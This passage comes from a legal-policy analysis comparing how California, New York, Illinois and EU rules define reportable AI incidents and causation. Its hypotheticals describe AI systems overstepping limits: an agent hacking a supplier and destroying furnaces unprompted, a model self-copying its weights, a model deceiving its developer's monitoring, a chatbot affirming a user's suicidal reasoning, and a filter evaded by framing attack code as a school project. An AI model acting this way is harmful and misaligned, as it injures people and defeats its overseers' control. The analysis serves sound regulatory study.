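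A stricter reading also requires that the harm would not have happened without the model. Foster defends this reading of the British cases, and the working group's advice on marginal risk supports it in California, since a model that supplies only what attackers would have had anyway adds no risk. On the assumed figures, there is about a 1 in 6 chance that this group would not have caused the harm without the model. The model's developer would therefore not have to report unless better evidence, such as the chat log, raised that probability.

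The exclusion for public information fits poorly with the stricter reading, under which a contribution must be necessary. Help that was easily available elsewhere would usually fail that test already, so the exclusion would be mostly redundant. The committee lists the exclusion among the concessions to opponents, which suggests that opponents feared the phrase would cover unnecessary help. Defenders of the stricter reading can reply that legislators often add clauses for reassurance, and that the software exclusion also looks like one.

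Alternatively, a material contribution could be a material increase in the probability of the harm. This reading fits a definition about future risk, and it is the only one that a developer can apply before release. Whether an increase is material depends on how it is measured, since a rise from 5% to 6% is a 20% increase in relative terms but only one percentage point. The text gives this reading less support, because the drafters wrote "materially increased" risk in the deception category, while the definition of catastrophic risk refers to contributing to deaths and damage.

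"Material" could also mean important, a higher standard than "more than trivial." SB 53 seems to use the word this way when it forbids "materially false" statements and requires developers to publish a "material modification" of their safety frameworks, and courts prefer to give a word one meaning throughout a statute. The software exclusion also supports this reading, because it implies that a model can be one cause of a harm without contributing materially to it. The nerve agent developer could then argue that finding the ingredients, building the equipment and releasing the agent mattered more than the one step its model solved. But this reading gives no way to measure importance, and a developer can nearly always name something that mattered more. For weapons, the requirement of "expert-level assistance" already excludes minor help.

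For incident reports, the text best supports the more-than-trivial reading, which gives the exclusion for public information a purpose and fits the drafters' choice of verbs. Developers can still reasonably argue for requiring necessity, because California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous. Under either reading, risk assessments before release need an estimate of added probability, so applying the same two words may require different methods before and after a harm.

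SB 53 does not give any California agency the power to decide by regulation what counts as a material contribution. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. Since only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, a court might not interpret the standard under this act until the Attorney General brings a case that depends on it.

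### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), more than three months before SB 53 became law. The bill was closer to SB 1047. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and it used SB 1047's causal wording. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model.

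The 2025 text also had a rule for harm that another person inflicted. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. This rule put tort law's limits on remote causes into an AI safety statute. The developer of the model that helped the nerve agent group could have disputed all three conditions.

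Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the agreed changes brought it closer to SB 53. The amendment was introduced in January 2026 and signed in March, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. The amendment repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one.

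The new text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It uses "materially contribute" in the same two places and has the same exclusions and the same four kinds of critical safety incident, with the same causal verbs. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50.

The rule for human attackers disappeared. New York's act instead has a much weaker clause, which SB 53 lacks. It provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer "from asserting" that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. The clause lets a developer make this argument but does not establish that the argument succeeds. The argument would be more useful in a damages suit than in a dispute over a missing report, because the model may still have contributed to the harm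 even if the group is responsible for releasing the nerve agent.

The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The office may also adopt rules to implement the act, so it could define what counts as a material contribution. Such a definition would not bind California, but companies subject to the same wording in both states would have a strong reason to follow it in both.

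### Illinois and the law firms' paraphrases

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and the same four kinds of incident. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers.

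A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, still used SB 1047's phrase. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model". The legislature enacted "materially contribute" instead, which is slight evidence that the phrases differ in meaning, though a wish to match California and New York would explain the choice equally well.

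The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes all of them as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company that relied on law firms' summaries might think the causal standard differed between kinds of harm. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the risk that a developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the casualties or "result in" the property damage. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers to risks that "foreseeably contribute" to the harm and an exclusion for harm that the model did not "materially cause".

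The differences could affect whether a developer has to report. Suppose a model acting without supervision takes part in an attack on a payment network that causes $1.4 billion in losses, but the other software in the attack would have done the same damage without it. If the test for property damage were "result in", the developer could argue that the loss did not result from its model, but under "materially contribute", the developer might well have to report.

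The statute applies the same test to casualties and property damage, because "materially contribute to" is the only verb before both. The California committee's analysis presents the same definition as a list, in which the developer's activity will "materially contribute to either" outcome. The phrase "foreseeably contribute" is inaccurate because the statute uses "foreseeable" to describe the risk and "materially" to describe the contribution. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly reports that the exclusion in all three states also depends on whether the model materially contributed to the harm.

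### Deadlines and penalties

California's reporting duty was the only one of the three in force during 2026. Illinois delays the audits and the duty to publish safety frameworks until 2028, but it sets no later date for incident reports, so that duty starts with the rest of the act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
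| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
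| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

SB 1047 would also have set a 72-hour deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. New York and Illinois later adopted the 72-hour deadline, but not penalties that grow with the size of the model.

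When causation is uncertain, the date a reporting deadline starts running may matter as much as the deadline's length. Suppose the nerve agent attack happens on March 1, 2027. On March 4, the developer finds chats that give it a reasonable belief that its model contributed, and on March 20 it finishes its investigation and is sure. New York and Illinois would require a report by March 7. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20 and had until April 4. The Attorney General could answer that the developer discovered it on March 4 and the report was due on March 19. All three states let a developer amend its report later, which weakens the case for waiting until the cause is certain.

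The meaning of "materially contribute" also affects these dates. If any more-than-trivial contribution is enough, the chats alone could support a reasonable belief on March 4. If the contribution had to be necessary, the developer would also need some evidence about what the group could have done without the model, and the 72 hours might not begin until then.

Every company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

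The reporting deadlines don't help if the evidence is gone. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. If a company deleted its chat logs after 30 days and the nerve agent group had asked its question six months before the attack, the company might never learn the facts that would trigger the deadline.

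## 2025 to 2026: How EU bodies interpret an indirect cause

The American laws leave the meaning of "materially contribute" to the courts and, in New York, to possible future rules. The EU has two different readings of "directly or indirectly", both from 2025. The Commission's draft guidance for providers of high-risk AI systems applies a but-for test, which depends on whether the harm would have happened without the system. Under the Code of Practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, reporting depends on whether the model's "involvement" led to harm, and the Code does not mention what would have happened without the model.

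### The but-for test in the draft guidance

The European Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* in September 2025. Under section 2.3, an AI system's incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. A looser version in brackets requires only that it be "reasonably likely" or "more probable" that the harm would not have happened.

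Those two phrases can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue, the ambulance arrives half an hour late, and the patient dies. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 such patients die even if help comes at once, and 90 die if it comes this late. The delay then accounts for 30 of the 90 deaths, so there is about a 33% chance that prompt help would have saved this patient. He would more probably have died anyway, so the provider could conclude that its system was not a cause. But a one-in-three chance is arguably "reasonably likely", and under that wording the provider would have to report the death.

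The result also depends heavily on the words "in its concrete form". The figure is 33% if the harm is simply the patient's death, but if the harm is his death that evening, after half an hour on the kitchen floor, the delay was clearly necessary for it. The words "as it did" caused the same problem in the British debate about material contribution. Taken literally, the Commission's wording would bring its but-for test close to a contribution test. The Commission probably did not intend this, given how far it narrows the definition elsewhere, but it does not limit how much detail counts.

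The Commission based its list of serious health harms on the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, which it credits in a footnote. It did not adopt the guidance's causation rule, which requires a manufacturer to report unless it can reasonably exclude its device as a contributory cause. Under that rule, a manufacturer would have to report if there were a 33% chance that its device contributed to the harm. The Commission gives no reason for treating AI providers more leniently.

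### Four examples of indirect harm

Two of the draft's four examples are medical. In one, an AI system misreads a scan, and the physician who relies on it makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. In the other, a system classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. In the third example, a credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, so a lender refuses them a loan. In the fourth, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants.

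In all four cases, the harm occurs after a single person or organization uses the AI's output for its proper purpose. The cases resemble the wrong laboratory result that probably gave rise to the words "directly or indirectly", and they confirm that a human decision based on an AI's output does not break the causal chain. They do not cover longer chains, such as when one company's system passes an error to another's, and none involves an attacker.

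The examples illustrate indirect causation, but some may not require a report under the AI Act. If the two medical systems are medical devices, their makers report physical harm under device law instead. The single refused loan would probably not meet the draft's threshold for breaches of rights.

The hospital, bank or employer using an AI system, rather than the company that built it, usually discovers indirect harm. The Act calls these users deployers and requires them to inform the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's obligations.

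### Does the misuse limit exclude crime?

The Commission recognises causation only when people use the system for its intended purpose or when their use is a "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected user errors. Article 3(49) contains neither condition.

Suppose a police officer uses a face recognition system to find his former wife and then attacks her. Deliberate misuse like this can still be reasonably foreseeable under the Act, even though no provider sells the system for that purpose. The test is whether the human behavior behind the misuse is reasonably foreseeable, and the user need not have acted in good faith. A provider whose manual forbids private searches would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one.

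The better view is that the limit excludes unforeseeable uses, whether criminal or not, but does not exclude foreseeable crimes. The provider could argue from the word "wrong" that the Commission meant to exclude all wrongful use, but that would make the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" pointless, because misuse is always wrong in some sense. The provider might still not have to report under the but-for test if the officer would have found her some other way.

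The draft does not apply to the chatbot in the hospital attack, but the same reasoning would make the attack a foreseeable misuse. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for attack code has foreseen them. A bigger obstacle to reporting is that the Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, giving misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behavior as examples. A coding assistant that fixes code is performing as planned, so its actions would not fit this description.

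The chatbot may still have malfunctioned. The Commission's definition of a malfunction includes a failure to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation, under foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the documentation claims that the chatbot refuses to repair attack code, repairing the attacker's code was a malfunction. Oddly, a provider that promises less in its documentation would therefore have fewer malfunctions to report.

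### Narrower harms

The draft defines serious harm to health fairly broadly, including a temporary impairment of a bodily function, a condition that requires a hospital stay, and a psychological illness that prevents significant life activities. The Commission interprets the other categories more narrowly.

The Act covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the draft, a provider would report only infringements that "significantly interfere" with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". A provider of recruitment software would therefore have to report a system that excludes women in general, but not the rejection of one woman. The draft gives no number for "large scale", so a provider that finds 40 unfair rejections among 10,000 applications could not be sure whether to report them.

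The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure include damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, the loss of records that nobody can reliably restore, and the loss of a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ends when engineers reset the equipment would not qualify. If the provider does not know after two days whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report. The Commission does not clearly call for a report when the doubt is about causation.

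The infrastructure category may rarely matter for AI systems that help run infrastructure. Operators of power, gas, water and digital networks already have to report serious disruptions under two other EU laws, on cybersecurity and on the resilience of essential services. The Commission concludes that, under Article 73, providers of AI for those networks need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In one of its examples, an AI system that decides which areas lose power when supply runs short systematically cuts off poorer areas. The provider would report the discrimination but not the outage. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the draft, which treats some disruptions reported under the cybersecurity law as serious incidents under the AI Act too.

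Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive but should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". For a power plant that cost €2 billion, the minimum is €100 million, so an AI error that did €90 million of damage would fall short, while one that destroyed a €400 laptop would qualify. The Commission also lists cultural value, effects on people's livelihoods, the permanence of the damage and any further damage it causes as factors, but does not explain whether they could outweigh the 5% minimum. The percentage is hard to apply to data that nobody bought.

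### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The Code's incident rules are in its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must report if its model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a listed harm, or if it suspects such a link "with reasonable likelihood".

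| Latest date for the initial report | Result of the model's involvement | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach | No |
| 10 days | Death | Yes |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Yes |

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Suppose the police tell the chatbot's maker on May 4 that the hospital attacker used its model and that a patient died. The chat log shows that the model fixed his code. The report on the death is due by May 14, or by May 9 if the maker treats the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

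"Involvement" is a broader starting point than the draft guidance's "incident or malfunction", because a model can be involved in a harm while working as its developer intended. Commitment 9 is also not limited to intended use or foreseeable misuse. A provider could still argue that "led to" requires but-for causation, as it does in the Commission's draft, and that the attacker would have succeeded with a search engine instead.

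The required contents of the report count against that argument. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, and the provider's response. A later root-cause analysis describes the outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed or that the user got around. For the hospital attack, it might describe a message in which the man called his code a school project, and a filter that failed to block it. The analysis explains why the model helped, but none of the required items covers whether the attacker could have managed without that help. That would be a strange omission if the duty to report depended on the answer.

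The Code's signatories promise to devote resources to incident reporting that fit the severity of the incident and the "degree of involvement" of their model. A model that only translated the ransom note would therefore justify a shorter investigation, but the Code sets no minimum contribution for reporting.

The Code may be broader because it covers fewer companies than Article 73. Its chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, so even a loose test would produce a manageable number of reports. Article 73 will apply to every company that sells recruitment or credit scoring software in the EU.

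The Code also addresses lost evidence, which the American laws largely leave to the developer. One of its recitals warns that companies may lose or overwrite relevant information before they learn of an incident, so signatories undertake to track it in advance. They also promise to check sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other firms how to report problems to them. They must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must keep the records for at least five years, but this does not help if a company deleted the attacker's chats before anyone complained.

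EU negotiators removed near misses from the Act's definition, but the Code still gives them a limited role. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to three measures that require signatories to consider near misses, for example when deciding whether to reassess their safety frameworks. A report on a serious incident can also include data on near misses. But a near miss alone does not require a report, so the AI Office might learn about a series of near misses only after a later incident has caused harm.

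### The added category of cybersecurity breaches

The five-day deadline applies to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of secure storage by a thief or by the model itself. Such a breach need not cause any of the Act's four harms. If thieves copy a company's weights and do nothing else, nobody is hurt and the company can still use its model. Even the draft guidance's test for damage to property would not clearly cover the theft.

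On a narrow reading, the breach category only shortens the reporting deadline. If a cyberattack destroys a factory's machines, the signatory must report within 5 days instead of 15, but a breach without any of the four harms requires no report. The Code's glossary supports this reading because it gives the AI Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation of the same term, and the Act defines "serious incident".

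On a wider reading, the breach itself is the event to report. Commitment 9 lists it alongside death and property damage as a result of the model's involvement, and specifically includes the copying of weights, which rarely hurts anyone immediately. Under the Code, commitments are also to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The drafters probably wanted reports of stolen weights. But because of the glossary, it is doubtful that a signatory would break even its own promise by not reporting a theft that caused no harm.

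The Code is voluntary, so the legal duty comes from Article 55. Signing the Code is a way to show compliance with that article, and a company that ignored the five-day category would weaken its claim to have complied. But the AI Office could fine the company only if it proved a breach of the Act, which would be difficult if none of the four harms had occurred.

Companies that did not sign the Code are not bound by its five-day deadline. They must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 and show by other means that they comply. The AI Office could use the Code's deadlines as a guide to how much delay is undue. A non-signatory that took two months to report a death would struggle to explain why its competitors needed only ten days. The AI Office could make this argument about the harms listed in Article 3(49), but could not use it to add a new harm to the list.

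### Applying a definition about systems to models

In the draft guidance, the Commission accepts that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident "only in relation to AI systems". For models, it refers providers to Commitment 9 and to its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which explain how it applies the term to those providers. So the Commission does not think the word "system" excuses model providers from reporting. Its view carries particular weight because its AI Office enforces the duty. A court could still disagree, since guidelines cannot amend the Act.

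If a small firm builds a debt-collection tool on another company's model and the tool drives a borrower to suicide, the Code focuses on the model's involvement rather than on whose product the borrower used. A model provider that has signed the Code would have to report the death once it learned of it and reasonably suspected that its model's messages had contributed. The firm's instructions to the model would belong in the root-cause analysis as part of the inputs.

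The Commission published a separate reporting template for these models in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code contains the same principle. Hennis sees the principle as a way to counter the incentive to argue that an ambiguous event falls below the threshold. It probably helps, but a regulator's assurance does not prevent an injured person's lawyers from using a report if they obtain it.

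### Objections to the draft guidance

DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the Act's definition. Many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and companies complain that this makes it hard to build a reporting process. The draft addresses part of the criticism with a causal test, lists of examples and a percentage for property damage. But "large scale" and "reasonably likely" are hardly clearer than the words they explain, and the Commission left several of the examples blank.

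Companies may also have to report the same event several times. If a bank's credit scoring system fails and exposes customers' data, the event could fall under financial, data protection and AI rules. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on overlaps with other laws. Where another law already requires equivalent reports, the draft guidance's main solution is to require reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. For products such as lifts and toys, the Commission accepts that providers may have to report twice, and it promises to explain later how the laws interact.

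The large-scale requirement for rights is open to the opposite criticism, that it narrows the law too far. The legislators used the word "serious" for the other harms and left it out for rights, which looks deliberate. The Commission replies that Article 73 covers only *serious* incidents, and that without a filter authorities would receive reports that need no action. Filtering reports is sensible, but the Commission's reading of the text is weak because the definition itself determines what counts as serious. The requirement also conflicts with the Commission's stated aim of an early warning system. Discrimination by software often first appears as one or two complaints, so waiting until it is clearly large-scale would delay the warning.

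The foreseeability limit has a similar weakness. It spares providers from reporting bizarre accidents, but Article 3(49) has no such exception, and unforeseen failures may be the ones a regulator most needs to know about. Providers that rely on the limit take a risk, because the EU's courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

The consultation ended on November 7, 2025. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 the Commission's website still offered only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Until one does, the Commission can still change the proposed but-for test and 5% figure.

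### What applies in December 2026

The delay matters less than it would have, because a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to start. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on July 24, 2026. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the dates below come from the amended *Article 113*, and the later date for AI in regulated products comes from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

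| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including incident reports under Article 55 |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers over those providers, and the Act's remaining general rules, including Article 73 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

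The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. The most natural conclusion is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027. This would also explain why incident reporting appears to start 16 months before the duty to keep logs. Article 20, which requires providers to tell authorities about dangerous systems, was also postponed. If a recruitment system were found today to be rejecting every applicant over 50, its provider would probably not have to report it under either article, although discrimination law would still apply.

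The Act gives high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. A credit scoring system that a bank bought in 2026 and barely altered might therefore never come under Article 73. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified the grace period's scope. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, AI in machinery will be handled separately. The Commission must write the AI Act's incident-reporting duties into the machinery rules, and these should apply by August 2, 2028.

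The duty to report is already enforceable for general-purpose models. The AI Office can require information and evaluate models, and Hennis puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on September 11, 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

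The AI Office has begun by requesting information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In October, after the summer's AI break-ins, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

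According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to support stronger steps, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The AI Office has not publicly ruled on what "directly or indirectly" requires, and it might first have to do so if it decides to fine a company for a missing report.

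## Mid-2026: Which harms each standard captures

The AI Act and SB 53 differ in their causal words and in the harms they require, and SB 53 also has a list of conduct, which the AI Act lacks. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rightly finds that the two laws' reporting requirements "vary greatly", but this does not show how much of the variation comes from the causal words. One way to find out is to apply both laws to the same hypothetical cases, then exchange one element of the laws at a time.

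The table below covers eight cases, two of them in two versions. It assumes that each company built its AI on its own frontier model, has signed the Code of Practice, and already has to comply with every duty. These assumptions make the laws look broader than they are. A firm that sells recruitment software may never have trained a frontier model, in which case SB 53 would not apply to it, however much harm its software caused. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the EU rules for recruitment software and medical devices, as the National Law Review notes.

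The Article 3(49) column shows whether an event is a serious incident under the but-for test in the Commission's draft guidance. The draft formally covers only high-risk systems, but it is the Commission's only detailed account of what "directly or indirectly" requires. In the SB 53 column, "materially contribute" means playing a more than trivial part in the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's definitions, so the results there should match once those laws take effect. "Doubtful" marks a case that a competent lawyer could argue either way.

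| Case | Article 3(49) | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diagnostic software misses a brain hemorrhage, the doctor sends the patient home, and she dies | Yes, but the maker reports under device law | Yes | No |
| 2. A recruitment system rejects 6,000 applicants because of their ethnicity | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. A user dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot | Doubtful | Probably | Probably not |
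| 4a. A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people, though the attackers had another source | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| 4b. The same attack seriously injures 40 people | Doubtful | Probably | Probably not |
| 5a. An agent breaks into a company unprompted and does $20 million of damage | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| 5b. The same break-in does $1.2 billion of damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
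| 6. Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No | Doubtful | No |
| 7. A model deceives its developer's monitoring outside a test, and nobody gets hurt | No | No | Doubtful |
| 8. An attacker seriously injures 60 people with a model's answer that is also on a public website | Doubtful | Probably | No |

The EU rules cover more of these cases than SB 53 does, as their lower harm threshold would suggest. But SB 53 covers the chemical attack with 60 victims more clearly than Article 3(49) does, and it is the only one of the three that might cover the deception.

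### A misread scan and a biased filter

If nine in ten patients with this kind of hemorrhage survive when surgeons operate the same day, and almost none survive otherwise, a correct reading would have had about a 90% chance of saving the woman. The software's error would then pass even a strict but-for test. The doctor's decision to send her home only makes the causation indirect.

Her death is therefore a serious incident, but the software's maker reports it under device law instead of the AI Act. This exception for medical devices, in Article 73(10) as reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers only high-risk systems. Article 55 has no similar exception for models, so the provider of the underlying model would still have to tell the AI Office within the ten days set by the Code. A company that made both the model and the software would have to report the same death twice, even though this arguably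 defeats the purpose of the exception.

SB 53 excludes the case for two separate reasons. Only one person died, and misreading a scan is not on the law's list of conduct. Even if a faulty update killed 60 patients in one night, the developer would probably not have to report it in California.

The 6,000 rejected applicants should satisfy the Commission's requirement that a breach of fundamental rights be "on a large scale". The breach is the discriminatory rejection, not the lost job, so it does not matter that most of them would not have got a job anyway. The provider might argue more boldly that the employer's human recruiters used to reject the same people and would have continued to do so. This argument has some force under a literal but-for test, though few employers would help prove that their recruiters had done this.

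The Omnibus changed who receives the report. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The new Article 75(1a) (EUR-Lex) requires providers of such high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which then informs the authority in the provider's member state. Medical devices are excluded, so national authorities remain responsible for them.

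A provider normally has 15 days to report discrimination, but only two if it is also a "widespread infringement". This includes breaches that harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the provider's own. An Irish company whose software discriminated against job applicants in France and Spain might therefore have two days. However, the European Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, so it is uncertain whether the interests of job applicants would count.

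SB 53 does not cover the recruitment case, and loosening its causal standard would not change that. Nobody died, no property was at stake, and discrimination is not on the law's list of conduct.

### A death after months of conversation

The man in the third case had a history of depression before he started using the chatbot. He talked to it every night for five months. In the last weeks, it stopped directing him to a helpline and began to agree with his reasons for wanting to die.

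Whether he would have died without the chatbot is hard to know. Imagine a study finding that 50 in every 100,000 comparable men die by suicide in a year, and that 80 do among those who have conversations like his. The chance that the conversations made the difference for any one man who died would be at least:

(80 − 50) / 80 ≈ 38%

That falls short of "more probable", though it might be "reasonably likely", the other phrase in the Commission's draft. The conversations are also better evidence than an average. If he had been making plans for the summer until the chatbot changed its tone, the figure for him would be higher.

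The case is doubtful under Article 3(49) mainly because of causation. Whether it involved an incident or malfunction is easier to settle. If a company's documentation promises that its chatbot will direct suicidal users to help, the chatbot malfunctions when it stops doing so.

Under the Code, the provider must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model's involvement led to the death. A provider that has read the chat log would find it hard to deny that suspicion. The ten days begin when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement. That may be the day a newspaper publishes the conversations, since signatories promise to check media reports.

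In California, a single death could be reportable only as "loss of control of a frontier model causing death". SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the phrase more naturally describes a model that resists or escapes its developer's commands than a chatbot that abandons its safety training. The man's parents could argue that such a chatbot is no longer under its developer's control, but then nearly every harmful answer would count as loss of control, and the legislators would have had little need for a list of dangerous conduct.

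### Break-ins that destroy property

In the fifth case, a purchasing department asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to compare steel prices. The agent breaks into a supplier's network to find its price list and overwrites the software that controls the furnaces. Nobody is near the furnaces, but replacing them costs $20 million. In the larger version, the same software controls plants across the country and the bill is $1.2 billion.

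Causation is easy to establish here because nobody else contributed to the attack. The ruined furnaces can no longer serve their purpose, so the damage is serious under the Commission's draft. The Code gives the provider five days to report a cyberattack.

If the agent had only copied data and forced the supplier to shut its computers down for a week, the conclusion under the EU standard would be much less certain, because the draft's purchase-price test is poorly suited to data. Commentators already disagree about a real break-in of this kind, by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable under the AI Act, while Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to file the report it did.

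The definition of property in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) fits software better because it includes both tangible and intangible property. Lost data could therefore count toward the $1 billion threshold. A fall in share prices would not count, because the bill's amendments include an exemption for lost equity value, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. If $300 million of the $1.2 billion were a drop in the supplier's market value, only $900 million would remain, and the developer would probably not have to report.

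The $20 million break-in is far below the threshold. The answer is "probably not" rather than "no" because, on the wider of the two readings of SB 53, a catastrophic risk might partly materialize in a smaller harm. The supplier could also send its own report, since SB 53 provides for reports from the public, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only developers' reports.

A minor injury could change the result under SB 53. If a worker had broken a wrist running from the furnaces, the developer might have to report a loss of control causing bodily injury, regardless of the amount of property damage. Another $900 million of damage without an injury might not require a report.

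### Attackers who had another source

The group in the chemical attack cannot solve one step in making the weapon. It has already recruited a chemist, who would have had an 80% chance of solving the step within a week. The group asks a frontier model first, gets expert advice that evening, and releases the chemical in a train station two days later.

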